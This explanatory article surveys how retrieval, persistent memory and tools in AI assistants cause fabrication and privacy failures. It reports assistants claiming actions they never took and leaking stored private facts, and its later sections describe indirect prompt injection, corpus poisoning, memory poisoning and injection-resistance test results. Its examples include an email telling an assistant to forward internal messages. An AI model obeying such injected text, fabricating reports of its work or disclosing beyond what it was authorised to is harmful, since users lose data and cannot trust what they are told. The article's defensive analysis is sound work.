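# Retrieval, memory and tool use in AI assistants: new risks of fabrication and misplaced trust, and how they are assessed

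## What retrieval, memory and tools add to an assistant

An AI assistant is a large language model that a company offers as a product to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. The first widely used assistants could only chat, and their replies drew on what the model had learned in training and on the conversation so far. Developers have since added three features. Retrieval fetches documents when a question arrives. Persistent memory stores information about the user or about past work and brings it back in later conversations. Tools let the model send requests to other software, such as a search engine, a calendar or an email account. All three make an assistant more useful, but they also make possible failures that could not occur with chat alone.

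Even without retrieval, memory or tools, an assistant can get facts wrong. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, which makes it prone to inventing facts when a question is new or obscure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists wrong medication dosages and damaging inaccuracies about a person as examples of errors an assistant can make even when it has understood its task.

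A chat model can also reveal a secret. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah recalls a live OpenAI demonstration in which the presenters gave ChatGPT the names and gifts for a Secret Santa exchange and asked for an email to the group. The draft revealed everyone's gift to the whole group and added a reminder to keep the gifts a surprise. The secret came from the model's input, not from its training data. Retrieval, memory and tools remove two limits on such leaks in a plain chat: the input holds little besides what the user typed or pasted, and nothing goes to anyone else until the user copies it out.

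The *context window* is the model's input, meaning all the text it reads when it produces its next output. In privacy theory, "context" means the social situation in which people share information. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, called the word "mercilessly ambiguous" and found four meanings of it in the debate over one White House privacy proposal: a technical platform, a business model, an industry and a social domain. Here, *setting* means the social situation, such as a doctor's visit, a job application or a tenancy.

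### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types "write to my landlord about the late rent" to an assistant that can search the user's files and email, keeps a memory and can send messages. Before the model responds, the software around it, called the harness, assembles the context window. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness builds a list of items and gives each a role, which signals how much weight the model should give it. System items carry the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant items. The harness also includes descriptions of the available tools and puts the user's message last. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, where the user's message is only a small part of what the model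 receives.

For the landlord letter, the window might start with general rules from the company that made the model, instructions about tone from the firm that built the app, and some stored facts from memory. Those facts might be the user's address, a liking for short emails, a salary and a diagnosis of depression mentioned in a conversation in the spring. Many current systems put the stored facts in front of the conversation as text instead of searching the memory for relevant ones, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), so the diagnosis would be in the window whether the letter needed it or not. The model then calls a search tool, which adds the lease and the landlord's last two emails, none of them written by the user.

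The assistant's outputs go to several places. It sends a search query to the email software and a letter to the landlord, which cannot be recalled once sent. It may also save a new entry ("rent late in May") to memory. Finally, it tells the user that the letter is on its way. Unless the assistant stops to show its draft, this message may be the only output the user sees.

### The three cycles

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. These lists form the index. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. The harness adds those passages to the model's context window before the model answers.

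In the classic form, the system searches once, before the model generates anything. Mishra and colleagues regard this as the design's main weakness, because a vague question brings back poor passages and the system can't search again for better ones. For example, a search for "late rent" might return a dispute with a previous landlord. The model can also answer wrongly when the search finds the right passage, because models often miss relevant text in the middle of a long input. Newer systems let the model search repeatedly and rewrite its query, which helps with vague questions but also means that an early error can lead later searches in the wrong direction.

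Memory has a cycle of its own: write, consolidate, read back. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts it in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the model π produces an action a at step t from the current input x, what the function R reads from the memory M, and the current goals g. In the second, the function U computes the next state of the memory from its old state, the input, the action, outside feedback o and any reward signal r. Because each action depends on the memory and also changes it, a single bad entry can distort many later steps.

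U appends new records, but it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the system may then store the general rule that this user prefers day before month. This consolidation is useful when the generalisation holds. But the system could equally turn three late payments into "user is unreliable with money", which is a different sort of claim from the payment records behind it.

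Systems differ in how they decide what to save to memory. Some follow fixed rules, some let the model call a memory tool, and some train the model to manage its store. Claude Code used to save a note when the user pressed a key; according to Anthropic, it now saves relevant memories automatically. Users may lose track of what is stored. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how one community reasons about such memories, cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which people valued being remembered but had an incomplete idea of what the product stored.

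*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and how to delete. The paper therefore distinguishes memory from even a good search engine, which finds text, and a very large context window, which provides capacity.

Tools let a model run in an agent loop. A tool call is a structured request from the model to outside software, which returns its result as text. On each pass through the loop, the model produces either a tool call or a message to the user. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context window and queries the model again. An agent is a model running in this loop, and Bolin notes that it could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. When the context window gets too full, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues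 from there.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model reports that the agent has added a file the user asked for. The model generates this message in the same way as any other text, and the basic loop does not separately check that the file exists. Some tool calls have effects that are hard or impossible to undo; OpenAI's examples are sending an email and deleting a file.

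### When a flow of information is appropriate

The landlord needs to hear about the rent, but whether the landlord should also hear about the depression is a question about privacy. Researchers on AI assistants most often approach this question through contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, an article on surveillance in public places. Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on the norms of particular settings. Gathering information must suit the setting, and passing it on must obey that setting's norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not of their salary.

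Under the theory, then, a great deal of sharing does not violate privacy, because privacy is not the same as secrecy. A later statement of the theory, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), describes each flow of information by five parameters. The *subject* is the person the information is about, the *sender* passes it on and the *recipient* gets it. The *information type* is the kind of fact involved, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which the information is passed on, for instance in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it.

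*CI-Bench* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that books a medical appointment and passes the user's medical history to the office staff. The subject is the user, the sender is the assistant, the recipient is the medical office, the type is health information, and the transmission principle is the confidentiality between physician and patient. This flow is appropriate. If the same assistant puts the user's diagnosis in the letter about the rent, the subject, sender and type stay the same, but the recipient is now a landlord, who owes the user no medical confidentiality, so the flow breaches the norms under which the user shared the diagnosis.

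A list of forbidden topics would not solve this, because it would block the booking along with the letter. It would also wrongly block the salary, since Nissenbaum observes that building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances. She holds that a judgement needs all five values, because a description that leaves some out is ambiguous and people fill the gaps differently.

Persistent memory particularly strains such norms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the harm as "contextual migration", in which the system carries information into a setting with other norms, even though the user may have given it freely and even switched the memory feature on. The five parameters may not capture everything here. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth, for what someone uses the information for, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

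A more basic objection concerns agents, which can work across many settings at once and turn one instruction into actions on several services. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the relevant norms may then be hard to identify in advance. Whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory is in dispute. The objection has little force for letters to landlords, where the norms are old and fairly clear, but much more where an agent deals with other agents in arrangements for which nobody has settled expectations yet.

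### Fabrication and trust boundaries

Retrieval, memory and tools make two kinds of failure possible. One is *fabrication*, which is presenting a statement as fact, finding or completed action when nothing available to the model supports it. A fabricated statement can still be true. For example, an assistant that guesses the notice period in the lease has fabricated it even if the guess is right. If the assistant instead accurately repeats a mistake in the lease, it has made an error but has not fabricated anything, because the lease supports the statement.

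A *trust boundary* separates sources or people with different rights to instruct the assistant or to receive information from it. The boundary is breached when the model treats text as an instruction although its source has no right to give one, or when information reaches someone who has no right to it. An action also counts as a breach if nobody entitled to instruct the assistant asked for it.

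OpenAI draws the inward boundary by ranking sources by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and a layer of defaults. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The model should therefore treat an email from the landlord that reads "forward me the tenant's bank statements" as information about what the landlord wants, not as an instruction. OpenAI intends its models to behave this way but says its production models do not yet fully do so. The harness can label the email as a tool result, but the landlord's words and the user's reach the model as tokens in a single prompt, and the model has to be trained to act on the label.

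| Addition | New fabrications | New trust-boundary failures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | An answer credits a document with something it does not contain | The model obeys instructions in a fetched page or email (indirect prompt injection); a document reaches a reader with no right to it |
| Persistent memory | The assistant "recalls" something the user never told it, or turns a few records into a false generalisation | A fact from one setting surfaces in another; an outsider plants an entry that acts later (memory poisoning) |
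| Tools | The assistant reports a result it never received or an action it never took | The agent acts, spends or discloses beyond what the user authorised |

An error in one cell of the table can spread to others. Suppose the model invents a five-day grace period in the lease. With tools, it can put this claim in a letter to the landlord, and with memory, it can store "lease allows five days' grace" for next month. When the claim comes up again, something in the context window supports it, so repeating it is no longer a fabrication by the definition above, even though the claim is still false.

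### Many tries

An assistant that handles someone's post every day has many chances to fail. If it fails on each letter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n letters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 2% and 50 letters, that chance is about 64%.

Actual failure rates are less uniform than this. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, stored facts about invented users and had it write messages for a range of tasks. When the model did each task once, 9.6% of the facts that it should sometimes have withheld appeared in at least one message where they did not belong. With five attempts at each task, the share was 25.1%, whereas the formula with p = 9.6% and n = 5 predicts about 40%. The likely reason for the gap is that p differs between facts. Some leak almost every time, so repeating the task adds little, and others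 hardly ever leak. If the same 9.6% of facts had leaked on every run and the rest never, five runs would still have given 9.6%. When runs are independent, the formula is exact for a single fact with a known p, but it gives an upper limit when applied to the average p of many facts.

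## Answers that the retrieved documents do not support

The basic RAG design has no step that checks the model's answer against the retrieved text. Suppose the user with the late rent asks, "How many days late can I pay before my landlord can charge a fee?" The 2024 lease allows seven days, a figure that appears only in Schedule B at the back. In January 2026 the landlord and the user signed an amendment that cut the period to three days. The correct answer is three, but an assistant can make a mistake at any stage from the search to the citation.

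### From the search to the citation

The search may miss the right passage. A query about late rent might return the lease on the user's previous flat, which allowed ten days, and the model would then answer "ten". If the search returns nothing or fails, the model may guess.

In the audit behind Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), most errors occurred because the chatbot had not found a page with the right facts. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services and put them to six commercial chatbots. The three best chatbots answered 94% to 96% correctly. The researchers had language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts.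 When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

Accuracy was lowest on questions in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models read Hindi fluently, but the search often returned English pages. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper on the same audit, the models cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some pages may have been missed for legal reasons, because the BBC restricts crawling of its site and a chatbot whose developer respects the restriction may be unable to reach the article that a question came from.

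A search can find a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer. For example, the assistant might retrieve a lease clause that lets the landlord charge a fee "after the period in Schedule B" without retrieving Schedule B. It should reply that it cannot tell how long the period is. If it writes "five days" instead, it has fabricated the figure.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how six deep research agents, which search many times and then write a report, handle questions that have no answer. They used 25 answerable questions and 25 that they had altered, for instance by changing a date, so that no answer existed. Gemini's agent correctly rejected none of the unanswerable questions, Grok's rejected 8%, Qwen's 72% and Salesforce's 80%, but the Qwen and Salesforce agents also failed every answerable question. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on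 both kinds. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to produce hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported statements), so ordinary questions should cause fewer failures.

A question with a false premise can also lead to an unsupported answer, because no document can support the answer it asks for. When the Stanford researchers put one wrong detail into each question about US and Canadian news, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The most vulnerable model accepted the premise and invented details to match it 64% of the time. Noticing the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

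Documents can also conflict or go out of date. If the search returns Schedule B without the amendment, the model answers "seven days", which was true until January. If it returns both, the model has to work out that one replaces the other. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could easily mislead a tenant.

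Fast-moving news causes the same problem. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) adds that the assistants struggled to stay current on European leaders and the new pope.

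Even when the amendment reaches the context window, the model may override it with what it learned in training. If most leases in the training data allowed five days, the model may write "five" even though the amendment gives the correct figure. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that models still fabricate names and figures when the retrieved text contains the right ones. It is hard to tell from answers alone how often this happens, since an assistant that names the wrong pope may have found an old page or ignored a new one. Stanford's finding that chatbots with a correct source nearly always answered correctly suggests that overriding is rare for news. But same-day news is an easier case, because the training data usually contains no conflicting account.

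Finally, the model can give the right figure but cite a document that does not support the sentence. It might write "three days, after which the fee is £40" and cite the amendment, which sets no fee.

To measure such errors, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, put hard questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming to a range of models. They asked two follow-up questions each time and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a judging program checked whether each source existed and fetched its full text to check whether it supported the claim. In one case, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the test's answers must not change over time.

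Web search improved the references much more than the content. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, both models from late 2025. Even with search, the content of 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's lacked support. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to the many papers that exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved.

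Models also differ widely in how often they invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited academic citations from ten models and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models with the lowest rates also produced the fewest citations, so their lower rates may come partly from citing less.

In the EBU study, 31% of the 2,709 news answers had a significant sourcing problem, a category that includes answers with no source at all. Gemini raised the average considerably, with a rate of 72% compared with an average of 18% for the other three products. One Gemini answer credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The answer also presented the programme's satire as fact.

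### Faithful answers that are false

Researchers call an answer *faithful* when the retrieved documents support it. A faithful answer can still be false. For example, if the search returned only Schedule B, the answer "seven days" is faithful but wrong. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) measures only faithfulness, arguing that a RAG system is supposed to answer from its passages.

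One question in the Stanford HAI audit was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article the question was based on gave 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%, answered "10%", and was marked wrong because the audit used the BBC's figure. The chatbot's answer agreed with the page it had retrieved, and whether it was false depends on which publication had the better figure.

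This limits what automatic checking can achieve. A program that compares the answer with the retrieved documents could catch the invented five days and the £40 fee. It would miss the ten days from the old flat and the seven days from the outdated schedule, because a retrieved document supports each of them. Catching those errors requires a better search or an independent reason to doubt the document, which may be old, mistaken or planted to deceive.

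### When one search leads to the next

An agent that searches repeatedly reads its own earlier conclusions along with the documents. Mishra and colleagues describe the process with two updates to the agent's working memory M, which in practice is mostly its context window:

after a search: Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

after a reasoning step: Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {cₜ}

The text that a search returns and the conclusions that the model generates go into the same memory, and the model uses everything in it to choose its next query. An invented conclusion can therefore influence the next search just as a real document would. Suppose the model wrongly concludes that a user who rents a flat has a commercial lease. It then searches for the rules on late fees in commercial leases, finds reliable pages and reports them accurately. The citations are all correct, but the advice is wrong because it applies to a different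 kind of lease.

Zhan and colleagues looked for this pattern by breaking each agent's visible work into single claims and planned actions. On their 100 difficult tasks, 10% to 15% of all claims were fabricated. In the five agents whose planning the researchers could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. Even at these low rates, such actions accumulate over a long task.

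Errors that led to other errors tended to occur early. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of them occurred in the first third of the work. The agents also made much less use of passages they found late, even when the later searches returned more relevant pages. So an agent may find a document that could correct an early mistake when it is least likely to use it.

Checking only final answers would miss some of these faults. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which locates errors within agents' records of their work, describes runs in which an early wrong candidate survived later checks, and others that reached the correct answer on unsupported evidence. A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary conversation, where Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones.

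### Finding and repairing unsupported claims

Much of the work on detection uses RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that Niu and colleagues published in 2024. Each answer comes with its source text, and human annotators marked the exact words that the source does not support. The models were asked to answer questions, summarize text and write descriptions from structured data. In the test portion, 35% of the 2,700 answers contain at least one marked passage.

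The most direct method asks a second language model whether the source supports each sentence. It works fairly well but costs a lot of computing. Bouke's cheaper method looks for the mark that overriding and guessing should leave. A scoring model calculates how probable each word of a finished sentence is with the documents in view, and then again without them:

gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, c) − log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

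In this formula y is the sentence, |y| is its length in tokens and c is the set of retrieved documents. If the sentence came from the documents, removing them should make it much less probable, so the gap is large. A small gap suggests that the sentence came from somewhere else.

On RAGTruth, the method rated a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the scoring model, compared with 50% for guessing. The smallest scoring model needed about 1/47 of the computation of a language-model judge, but the judge was more accurate. The method works worst on short factual answers. If the scoring model can already supply the answer from its training, removing the document changes little, so a well-supported sentence looks suspicious.

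Jia and colleagues check individual names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer against the retrieved text. They then repeat the check after small changes, such as removing the best-matching passage, because a match that is only a coincidence of wording should then disappear. On answers from LLaMA2-13B, a 2023 model, the equivalent figure was 88%.

Detecting a faulty answer does not correct it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to repair such answers. Their detector flagged 916 of the RAGTruth test answers, and 81% of those contained an annotated error. It missed another 203 faulty answers. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims rated below 50% were sent for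 repair.

The simplest repair deleted the unsupported claim. The next tried to replace it with a passage from the source, and the most complex had a model rewrite it. If the new text failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler repair. One answer said that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the other two methods kept the prison term. Replacement could also go badly wrong. In another answer, it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a sentence about its menu.

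Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content. The last three columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers that did.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

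All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the benefit differ widely. The gain from deletion is nine times as large under Qwen as under Gemma, and the gain from rewriting is about 18 times as large. Gemma marked more than 94% of the answers as containing unsupported content regardless of the repair, which left little room for improvement. Qwen's figures may be too high because the same model had selected the claims for repair and would probably rate the result favorably.

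Deletion also has an advantage on this measure, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete or useful. There is good reason to suspect some damage, because the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators had considered clean. Of the claims it selected for repair that the researchers could match to the annotations, only 40% overlapped with an error that a person had marked. The experiment suggests that repair removes some sound content along with some unsupported content, but it does not give a dependable figure for either.

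### Where retrieval helps

Retrieval works best on questions with short, easy-to-find answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search. About 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so this is close to the maximum. Their own benchmark asks for detailed answers on specialised subjects, where the benefit varies widely. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed the check or, for programming, the percentage of whole answers that failed.

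| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

Search helped both models greatly with research papers and medical guidelines. It did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus on programming, where the rates rose slightly. These figures also depend on a judging program. In a small check, the program agreed with human annotators on 88% of its decisions about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. That is accurate enough to trust the large drops, but not differences of two or three points.

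In law, where the record is longer, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that answer from databases of real legal sources and found hallucination rates of up to 33%. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study and found similar percentages. However, they counted single claims in long answers from general-purpose models, so the similarity does not mean that hallucination rates have stayed the same. Their results do show that strong models with access to sources still had this problem in late 2025.

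Some errors can be corrected without retrieval. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question again in up to 30 paraphrases. If any version produced the right answer, the model already had the knowledge, and a change of wording or settings could often bring it out. The errors that no rewording fixed remained the hardest to correct even with outside knowledge, although these are the errors that should call for it. They also found that most papers concluding that models need external knowledge had never tried rewording first, so retrieval may be getting credit for correcting some errors that rewording could have fixed.

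Obscure but real subjects are especially difficult. Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers, and about others that did not exist. The models declined to answer more often when the subject did not exist, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. Retrieval could help most with obscure subjects, because the model learned little about them in training, but a search is also likely to find the fewest good pages about them.

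Retrieval adds a more convincing kind of error, in which an assistant cites a real paper that does not support its claim. Readers can expose a nonexistent paper with a quick search, but they can catch this error only by reading the paper. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The assistants rarely gave users a reason for doubt, refusing only 0.5% of the news questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC round.

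The products are improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The Stanford audit also suggests improvement, with accuracy above 90% for the best chatbots, although its multiple-choice format inflates their scores. When the researchers asked for free-form answers instead, accuracy dropped by 16% to 17%.

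For users, the relevant comparison may be with ordinary web search, which can also return pages with false claims. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

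## Retrieved text that gives instructions or reaches the wrong reader

An outdated lease schedule can mislead an assistant by accident, but attackers also write text specifically for assistants to retrieve. Some of this text contains instructions, which the assistant may follow as if its user had given them, and some contains false answers. An assistant can also retrieve a genuine document and reveal its contents to someone who has no right to see them.

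### Why a model can follow a stranger's text

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. If a letting agency's website has a box for searching tenants by name, and the site pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type code that the database will run. Programmers call this SQL injection and prevent it with prepared statements, which fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database never runs.

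A language model has no such separation, since outside text and the user's request reach it in a single prompt. The model is trained to follow instructions, and an instruction in an email looks much like one from the user. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that the obvious fixes fail because nothing marks a token's privileges. Attackers can include delimiters in their own text if a developer uses them to mark outside text, and can claim a high rank if the developer ranks sources. A harness can partly address this by stripping out forged delimiters, but training a model to act on the genuine ones does not always work.

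Ignoring every instruction in outside text would not work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents sometimes need such text to function. A tool's documentation, for example, is supposed to change what an agent does. A tenant might also ask an assistant to pay the deposit as the landlord's letter describes. The assistant has to follow the payment instructions but disregard a line in the same letter that asks for last year's bank statements. Both instructions are polite and come from the same person, so the assistant can tell which one to follow only from the user's request.

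### How an injected instruction works

Instructions embedded in retrieved documents can divert a model. Researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) cites *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) on how it works.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden text telling an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the harness places the email in the context window, and if the attack works, the model uses the mail tool to forward the messages. The attacker does not need to choose a victim, because the same email can work on any assistant that summarises it. Even if it succeeded in only one inbox in a thousand, sending it to 100,000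 people would yield about a hundred sets of messages.

The harm from an injected instruction depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only searches might give a slanted answer, while one with tools can send data out. One with persistent memory may store the instruction and follow it weeks later. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

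According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to add instructions for visiting AI agents, and models would often follow them. Newer attacks resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on employees. One that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 took the form of a routine email about a company restructuring. Among several plausible office tasks, the email listed one to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to an outside system, and it stated that the assistant already had permission. In tests where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees, the attack worked half the time.

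Some companies use a filter to classify text as safe or malicious before the agent reads it. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. Nothing in the restructuring email looks wrong to a reader who does not know the company, so recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI therefore also restricts what an agent can send out after reading untrusted text, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

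### Documents planted to win the search

In *corpus poisoning*, an attacker plants a document containing a false answer, hoping it will be retrieved when someone asks a particular question. The document doesn't need to contain instructions, but the search must rank it above the genuine ones. Because the search looks for passages whose numerical representations are close to the question's, the attacker can raise the document's rank by repeating wording that users are likely to type. The passage must also state the false answer plainly enough for the model to adopt it.

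A dishonest landlord could publish a page that opens with the question "How many days late can I pay before my landlord can charge a fee?" and answers "one". An assistant that retrieves the page may tell a tenant "one day" and cite its source correctly.

Defences against injected instructions, such as training a model to ignore orders in documents, do little here because the planted page contains no instructions. Checking the answer against the retrieved text won't catch the problem either, because the answer matches the planted page. Better protection comes from controlling who can add documents to the index, or from comparing several independent sources.

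On the open web, other pages can provide that comparison, which may partly explain why chatbots did well in the NPR and NewsGuard test of false narratives. A company's private index may hold only one genuine document on a question, so there is less to compare a planted one with.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers call a ranking like OpenAI's an *instruction hierarchy*. A model learns it from examples in which sources conflict. A user might ask for something the system message forbids, or a web page might contain instructions to do something the user never mentioned. Training rewards the response that follows the higher-ranking source.

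Adversarial training produces such examples in large numbers. An automated attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, generates injections, the target model works on tasks that contain them, and training favours responses that complete the user's task without obeying the injection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the aim is to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions while still able to complete legitimate tasks. If training rewarded resistance alone, a model could score perfectly by ignoring all outside text, but it then couldn't pay the deposit as the landlord's letter describes.

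OpenAI also uses GPT-Red attacks to test the finished model. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number that succeeded fell from about 38 in a thousand to about two. The improvement was smaller for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new generation, for which Cross gives a figure of 97.13%.

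Attackers did better in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra in programming, tool use and computer use, where the model operates a screen as a person would. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

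Part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% arises because OpenAI's figure is an average over single attacks, while Gray Swan's allows 15 tries. The source of the attacks probably matters too. OpenAI trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, so a good result may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's methods. Gray Swan's attacks came from people trying to defeat a variety of models.

Another OpenAI test suggests that resistance to one form of injected text may not carry over to another. The company gave agents a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, even though it resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the posts. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke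 this behaviour, so the 52% does not indicate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### How rates vary with the task and the attacker

Anthropic reports that, on a nearly identical set of 1,804 Gray Swan attacks, attackers had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. Most of the successes occurred in computer use, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison had higher rates, mostly between 24% and 53%, with a low of 9.2%.

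These figures suggest that Claude models are harder to hijack, but the comparison is rough. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some. Attacks from the competitions also tend to work best on the models contestants targeted, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

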